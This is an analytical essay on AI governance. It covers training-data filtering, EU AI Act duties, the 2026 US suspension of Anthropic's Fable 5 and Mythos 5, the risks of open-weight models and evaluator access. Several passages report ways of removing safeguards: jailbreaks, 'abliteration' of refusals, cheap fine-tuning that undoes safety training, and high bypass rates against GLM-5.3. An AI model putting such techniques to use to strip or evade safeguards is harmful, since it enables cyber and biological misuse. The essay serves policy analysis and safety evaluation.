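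The more promising results come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts about dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. By the researchers' measure, the filtering was more than ten times as durable as earlier safeguards added after the main training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

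The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in a request, so an attacker who finds the right documents could supply what filtering removed. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering looks less suitable for cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous skill comes from being good at programming.

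OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the data it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Using less of the data apparently had little effect. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, tried to remove the dangerous texts altogether.

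### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

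Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can take on these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

If a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

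If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is nearly 800 times the computing used by the company in the example.

A modifier who crosses the threshold for an ordinary model must document only the changes and the new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also take on the additional safety duties and notify the Commission.

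The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet its threshold. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should do the paperwork, since it spares thousands of small companies that adapt a model for ordinary business. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. Researchers undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training for under $200, which would have put them far below the threshold.

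## When governments decide who gets access

Until June 2026, US developers largely decided who could use their new models. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and it asked OpenAI to release a new model to a small group first. Only the order to Anthropic was legally binding.

### From the executive order to the release of Sol

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. According to Tom's Hardware, the earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and the final order reduced this to 30.

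*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. This period comes before even the first selected customers get the model, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release.

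Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the government's letter to 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

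On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the Trump administration had approved those customers. Hours later Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with its new classifier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 still went only to selected US organisations, with the government's approval. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

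| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis | Voluntary for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders agencies to set up early vetting | The president's authority over federal agencies | Yes |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement under export control law | No |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone | Anthropic's way of complying | Only in going further than the order |
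| 26 June | OpenAI limits Sol to about 20 customers | Government request, with no legal power made public | Formally, yes |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for listed organisations | Commerce lifts the licence requirement for them | Anthropic could use the permission but not widen it |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls | End of the licence requirement | Anthropic chose to relaunch |
| 8 July | Axios reports approval for Sol's broad launch | No legal power made public | Formally, yes |

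The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. This didn't formally contradict the order, but it showed developers that the statement gave them little protection.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The timing supports this. OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after a competitor lost its newest products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The think tank also suggests that the government was punishing companies for refusing its requests. That is less convincing in Fable's case, because Anthropic says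 it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test the model's safeguards, and the article identifies no request about Fable that the company refused.

It is also unclear how much control the government had over Sol's customer list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list of names. The press, however, described the customers as approved.

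### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce barred all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

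The harder legal problem is that the models never left Anthropic's servers. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague, US law can treat this as a "deemed export" to Brazil. But the engineer has to release the technology itself, and a Fable user receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone doesn't count as a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

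Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to release. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. I find this persuasive for ordinary users, but not for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably is a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where it barred those employees from using Anthropic's own model.

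Other lawyers were divided. Lawfare wrote that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework", while Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote on X that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access, Gizmodo reports. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to settle the question.

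### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An ordinary account doesn't require proof of nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and exempted US citizens abroad.

Even the identity checks for trusted access wouldn't have been enough to identify foreign nationals. The export rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Someone with a French passport may also have US citizenship or a US residence permit, and a driving licence usually proves neither. Anthropic would have needed to ask every user for evidence of citizenship or immigration status, check it, and handle any disputes.

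Anthropic may know that a business customer, such as a bank, is incorporated in Delaware, but not the nationality of each employee who uses the bank's account. If the bank has built Fable into an app, Anthropic may not know who the app's users are. Every such business would have had to screen its users too.

To obey immediately and keep Americans connected, Anthropic would have had to do this in under seven hours. It chose instead to withdraw the models from everyone. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that a shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making the harm from the order visible. That is possible, but Anthropic had no obvious way to keep the service running lawfully that evening.

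The partial return of Mythos 5 avoided the problem. Commerce dropped the licence requirement for listed organisations and "their foreign national employees", as well as for Anthropic's own. This in effect replaced a test of nationality with a test of employer, which Anthropic could apply. It may also explain why Mythos 5, whose customers were known organisations, came back before Fable, which was less powerful but open to the public.

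The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers. A hosted model also has a chokepoint, because the developer can switch off its servers. Anthropic did so within hours, but it had no way to block only the people the government wanted to stop.

### The arguments for and against

The administration's case began with Anthropic's own warnings. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought the warning had alarmed people but had some truth to it. In June, officials learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, the public version. According to Reddie, the information came from a researcher at Amazon, which hosts and invests in Anthropic,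 and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a report, because a government can lift a suspension later but nobody can undo an intrusion into a power company. Officials may also know about attackers' plans that they can't discuss in public. But a nationality rule is poorly suited to this danger, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal and a foreign spy can use an American's account.

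Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. But it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch of Sol but said this kind of approval shouldn't "become the long-term default".

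Alex Stamos, a security specialist at Stanford University and a former chief security officer at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He called the action a good way to lose the race with China. His claim about the industry is only an impression, since he offered no survey, but the press also described a broad group of critics. Gizmodo reports another complaint, that the ban kept American security professionals from using the models for defence.

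AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complaining that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models. She objected less to the decision than to how the administration made it: "No law. No process. No oversight." In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, confirmed to a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and said they didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026).

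### Did Fable 5 add any risk?

Critics often conflated two claims: that the jailbreak revealed only capabilities that other public models already had, and that Fable 5 itself was no more dangerous than those models.

The evidence for the claim about the jailbreak is fairly good. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and reported that other public models could find them without any bypass. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and likewise found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also present. The government published no evidence to the contrary.

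The claim about the model is much weaker. Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, which would be pointless if Fable couldn't find any such flaws. The company argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable" to those of existing models, but that depends on the safeguards holding. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected someone would probably find one eventually. By the time the order arrived, the public had only had three days to look for one.

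A better test would be to give Fable 5 (with the jailbreak), GPT-5.5 and a strong open-weight model the same unfamiliar code, then compare how many serious flaws each found and whether each could build a working exploit. A demonstration on old, simple flaws can't show whether a model is no better than its rivals or just hasn't been tested hard enough.

So the critics were probably right that this jailbreak didn't justify a recall, but probably wrong that there was nothing to worry about. Anthropic later added a classifier against this technique, but that doesn't show whether the flaw was serious, because a company would have good reason to build one either way to get its product back.

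### The rules by late 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, around the order's 60-day deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Keeping the test questions secret may be justified, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them, but the case for withholding the deadlines and the procedure for choosing trusted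 partners seems weaker.

Meanwhile the White House turned to self-regulation. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board review. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments cover how companies supervise their models, including whether a model enters systems it shouldn't, but not who may use the models.

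In the European Union, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

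The Commission normally has to give its reasons and hear the provider first, and the provider can go to the EU courts. An EU restriction would also be easier to carry out than the American one, because it would depend on where a company offers its model. Developers already block whole countries, though imperfectly, and don't need to know users' nationalities to do it.

Neither approach does much to stop a foreign group from renting American computers to train its own model or run an open-weight one. To address part of this problem, Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

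Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would first have had to work out which customers were foreign, which Anthropic couldn't do in an evening. Commerce hadn't finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The 2021 order survived, but it doesn't bind cloud companies without a final rule, and none seems to have followed. Cloud companies therefore still mostly set their own KYC policies.

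### Who should decide

Toh and Jain propose taking decisions about access away from developers. In their lowest tier, for learning, anyone could anonymously use deliberately limited models. A middle tier for research and business would require users to register, with stricter checks for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, through hosted access that records who did what.

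A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The model would be placed in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. This would stop a developer from avoiding checks by labelling a dangerous model "educational", but it could treat weak models too strictly. A weak model that runs on its own in a bank could end up in the top tier because of its field, even if it would be useless to an attacker.

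Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it quickly but without independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but tend to be slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer to have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify each model's tier. They also propose an international standards body to publish each tier's criteria, required evidence and access conditions. The US government's action in June 2026 complicates the comparison, because it came within days of Fable's launch. The government used a private letter instead of a legal threshold, and most of the objections to its decision follow from that choice.

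| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Accountability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees how people use it | To its owners and customers, mostly under rules it wrote | Usually a new application to the same company |
| US government, as it acted in 2026 | Intelligence on attackers, but needs the developer's help to test models | To Congress and the courts, though much of the evidence is secret | A lawsuit; the June order creates no enforceable rights |
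| European Commission | Can test models and appoint experts | Under a published law | A hearing, then the EU courts |
| Independent body | Depends on its staff, funding and access to models | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Could review decisions by developers, if it had the power |

Developers have the best technical knowledge, but Reddie points out that their commercial incentives don't always match the public interest. Governments can weigh threats that no company sees. They can also favour allies, which is a particular worry here because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a security risk. An independent body looks best in theory, partly because nobody has yet had to rely on one. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) calls the US government's testing institute a "bit player" and notes that Britain's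 is far larger and more powerful.

Dividing the work among developers, outside experts and government seems better than leaving it all to one of them. Developers could keep checking ordinary customers, outside experts could test the models, and a government with powers set out in law could handle the most serious cases. In an emergency, the government might have to act before a hearing, but it could still publish its reasons soon afterwards and let a court review them. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both ask for something close to this, although they disagree with the administration for different reasons.

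Even that arrangement would mainly protect developers. The AI Act gives the right to a hearing to the company that provides the model, and the central question in the lawsuit over Fable was what the government may demand of Anthropic. A hospital or security researcher left off a list of trusted partners could still appeal only to the people who drew up the list.

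## What restricted access costs in openness

A hospital that can't get onto a developer's access list can still download an open-weight model, if a good enough one exists, and so can an attacker. How much restricting a closed model helps or harms therefore depends on which models people can get without the developer's approval.

Hugging Face's staff couldn't use the leading closed models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that they instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

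### What an interface can replace

Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the strongest models, but they still give a long list of what open weights are good for. It includes private use, adaptation to neglected languages and fields, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies. Trusted access can replace some of this:

| Benefit | With open weights | What trusted access can offer instead |
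|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Anyone can study the weights and the model's internal activity | Tools that show selected researchers some internal activity |
| Reproducible research | Anyone can repeat a test on exactly the same model | A fixed version that stays available for a promised period |
| Private use | Requests never have to leave the user's own computers | Zero data retention, or hardware that hides requests from the developer |
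| Adaptation | Anyone can fine-tune the model for any purpose | Hosted fine-tuning, or a permissive model |
| Independence from a supplier | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy | Longer notice before a withdrawal |

Access through an interface can replace inspection of the weights only for research that the developer has anticipated. A researcher with the weights can change part of the model's internal activity and see how the answer changes. A researcher with only an interface has to ask the developer to build a tool for this, and the developer may be too busy or may dislike the research question.

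Reproducibility would be easier to restore if developers didn't often retire the models that researchers have tested. Once OpenAI removes GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, outsiders will no longer be able to use the API to check published results about the model.

No form of trusted access can give customers real independence. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from customers around the world because of an order from a government that most of them couldn't vote for. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the resulting doubts about relying on American AI. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order.

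Open weights have limits too. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish the training data, so outsiders can study the finished model but can't fully reconstruct how it was made. The largest models also need expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 744 gigabytes, about 23 times the memory of a top graphics card for home use. Most small organisations would have to rent the model from a hosting company and would lose some privacy. They would still be more independent than a closed model's customers, because they could move to another host with the same weights.

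### What an open model adds to the danger

Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They pointed out that a developer can't recall published weights and that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. For the most capable models, they recommended staged release and other forms of controlled access, which they thought could preserve many of the benefits of openness.

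*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for openness. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could do without it. For example, a test may show that an open model can write a convincing phishing e-mail, but criminals already have templates, search engines and other models.

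Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating how much open models add to the risk of misuse. The analyst identifies who might misuse the model and how, establishes how large that risk already is, and assesses how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the risk worse, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues found that most had skipped some, so the studies couldn't establish how much risk open models added.

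Toh and Jain recount that a US Commerce Department agency took a similar view that year. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if necessary.

Evidence of added risk in cybersecurity has grown, mainly because of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

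Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The team also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, a technique called "abliteration", and the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

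This covers Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step fairly well, because it compares the new model with ones attackers already had. It doesn't measure how much damage real attackers have done with GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has to justify its own restrictions, so independent tests matter more here than usual.

Advocates of openness reply that the model helps defenders as well as attackers, and Fasano and colleagues accept this. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thought this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

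An experiment with Firefox supports Papadatos on this point. Mozilla's code is public, so a security fix can become visible before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the user. Mozilla could shorten the delay between fix and update, but it can't make users install the update.

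Privacy also helps attackers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run teams of hacking agents on private hardware, with no provider watching. Anthropic caught the espionage group of 2025 because it was using Anthropic's servers. If the group had run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Z.ai would have had no activity on its servers to investigate.

The two arguments can be reconciled. Marginal risk is the right measure of what a release would add, and irreversibility is a reason to demand good evidence before publishing. Neither argument justifies restricting a closed model permanently. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing as well, blocking it on the closed model mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. Anthropic partly accepts this logic, since its rules for Fable 5 depend on what other widely available models can find.

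### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates the overall gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. It measures how much earlier closed models reached scores similar to those of the best open-weight models. In May 2026, it found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

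*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the gap more directly for cybersecurity. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, and allowed five attempts at each. Eight normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

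AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network without human help. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

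The four-to-seven-month range comes from only two open models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. Those networks also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Interconnects similarly criticises CAISI's and Epoch's comparisons for running models in simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools the models trained with.

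A lag also doesn't measure price. At advertised rates, one long attack on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

### Whether an open model matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If open models needed four to seven months to catch up with it, they would do so between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

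Open models might take longer to catch up, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of cyber skills. If open models stayed four to seven months behind the trend itself, they would take 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview's level, arriving between March and June 2027. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump.

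The first candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it jointly in July and found it significantly weaker than the latest closed models on cyber tasks, although The Decoder reports that it outperformed GLM-5.2.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these safeguards temporary, unlike the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, a restriction it can enforce only on its own servers.

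The answer depends on the test:

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, triggering known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, progress towards an exploit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Attacks with several dependent stages | Irregular, a security company | 3 of 13 scenarios | Leading models: 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |

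CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures. The two ExploitBench results differ so much because a model can earn points for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counts only finished exploits. Both use flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance.

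By late August, less than five months after the announcement, anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits for one browser component. Fasano and colleagues' conclusion that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived" goes too far if it means cyberattacks in general. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes Irregular's result as the best yet for an open-weight model, but it was still far below the results of closed models. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. Counting back from the model's release, that is roughly the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

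Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders at least four and a half months, and probably longer against attacks that require many steps. The value of that time depended on how quickly they could install repairs. The protection weakens as open models improve, while the harm to a defender without access stays the same. Developers have since released stronger models, and each release opens a new gap with open models. That is a reason to keep the newest model restricted and relax the rules on older ones.

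### Small models and selected code

Some critics thought the gap had never been as large as Anthropic implied. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the security company AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had used to show Mythos Preview's skill, isolated the relevant code and gave it to other models. All eight models it tried, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Another small open model worked out the main steps behind a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

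This was a useful check on the claim that only a very large model could understand such flaws. But AISLE had already done much of the searching by choosing the code. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions, of which five contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce five correct reports and about 1,000 wrong ones. That model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of the five flawed functions.

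Some flaws also can't be seen in a single function, because they arise from how distant parts of a program interact. Someone has to notice the connection before they can pick an excerpt to show the model.

Other reports of open models matching Mythos have similar limits. SecureWorld reports that GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos in June in targeted vulnerability-finding tests. CyberGym describes a known flaw to the model and asks it to trigger it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out how different this is from finding new flaws. According to the paper that introduced CyberGym, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine zero-days.

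Memorization can also make a model look better at searching than it is. Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 and found that the model had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of them. A model that has memorized a well-known program may also have memorized its published flaws, which won't help with a company's private code.

AISLE replies that the system around the model matters more than the model. Such a system can divide up the code, have a cheap model check every piece, and then run the suspicious pieces to see which fail. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) mentions AISLE's claim that it can outperform Mythos. Mozilla's experience supports part of AISLE's argument. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the sudden improvement in its results both to much better models and to better ways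 of steering them and filtering out noise.

Small models can therefore do more of the defensive work than the publicity around Mythos suggested. But they haven't reproduced the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which is the strongest reason for restricting access. Attackers need this ability, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had clearly advanced in it.

### Who is left out

Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to argue that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few companies. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give developers access for defensive work. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but many of these teams and developers did have to wait. In June, two months after the first companies got access, Anthropic named maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers among its priorities for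 later expansions of Glasswing.

Maintainers without access can still benefit, because a Glasswing partner may find a flaw in their software and report it. But the partner chooses what to examine, and the maintainer has to repair the flaw without the tool used to find it. With an open model, maintainers can check their own code before publishing it and decide which warnings are worth their time.

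A lack of money can be as much of an obstacle as a lack of permission. In February, OpenAI set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work, which helps groups that couldn't otherwise afford to do it. It looked for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. That is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it favours people who already had the means to build such a record.

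Applying for access is also harder for small organisations. A bank can assign someone to collect certificates and configure approved laptops, but at a charity with one part-time technician, this work may take longer than the security check it was meant to allow. A hosted product with limited uses, such as Anthropic's code scanner, suits the charity better than direct access to Mythos.

A better application form doesn't help people in unsupported countries. Someone who runs a hospital's network in China can't sign up with OpenAI or Anthropic, although the hospital may use the same software as one in Ohio. The Chinese hospital benefits when Glasswing partners repair that software, but nobody in the programme will examine the hospital's own systems. Chinese open-weight models fill part of this gap, so the restriction most affects defenders who need abilities that open models don't have yet.

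### Access for outside evaluators

People who test models for dangerous abilities often need more access than ordinary customers, including to versions without safeguards. Otherwise refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is, as they did in one of OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read answers. The developer may also turn off the classifiers and provide a version without trained refusals, so evaluators can measure what the model can do and then how much the safeguards prevent. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can examine all the internal activity and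 fine-tune the model themselves.

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss something. An attacker who steals the weights can fine-tune them, so an evaluator who can't do the same may underestimate what a thief could do with the model. Evaluators also need enough time. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That may be long enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result or design a new test for it.

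Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use the unguarded model for an attack, and that leaked details of a classifier's weaknesses would help other attackers. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. The paper suggests temporary accounts, records of everything evaluators do and interfaces that show internal data without releasing the weights. Developers already require similar controls from security companies, so the risks seem manageable for a small number of established evaluators.

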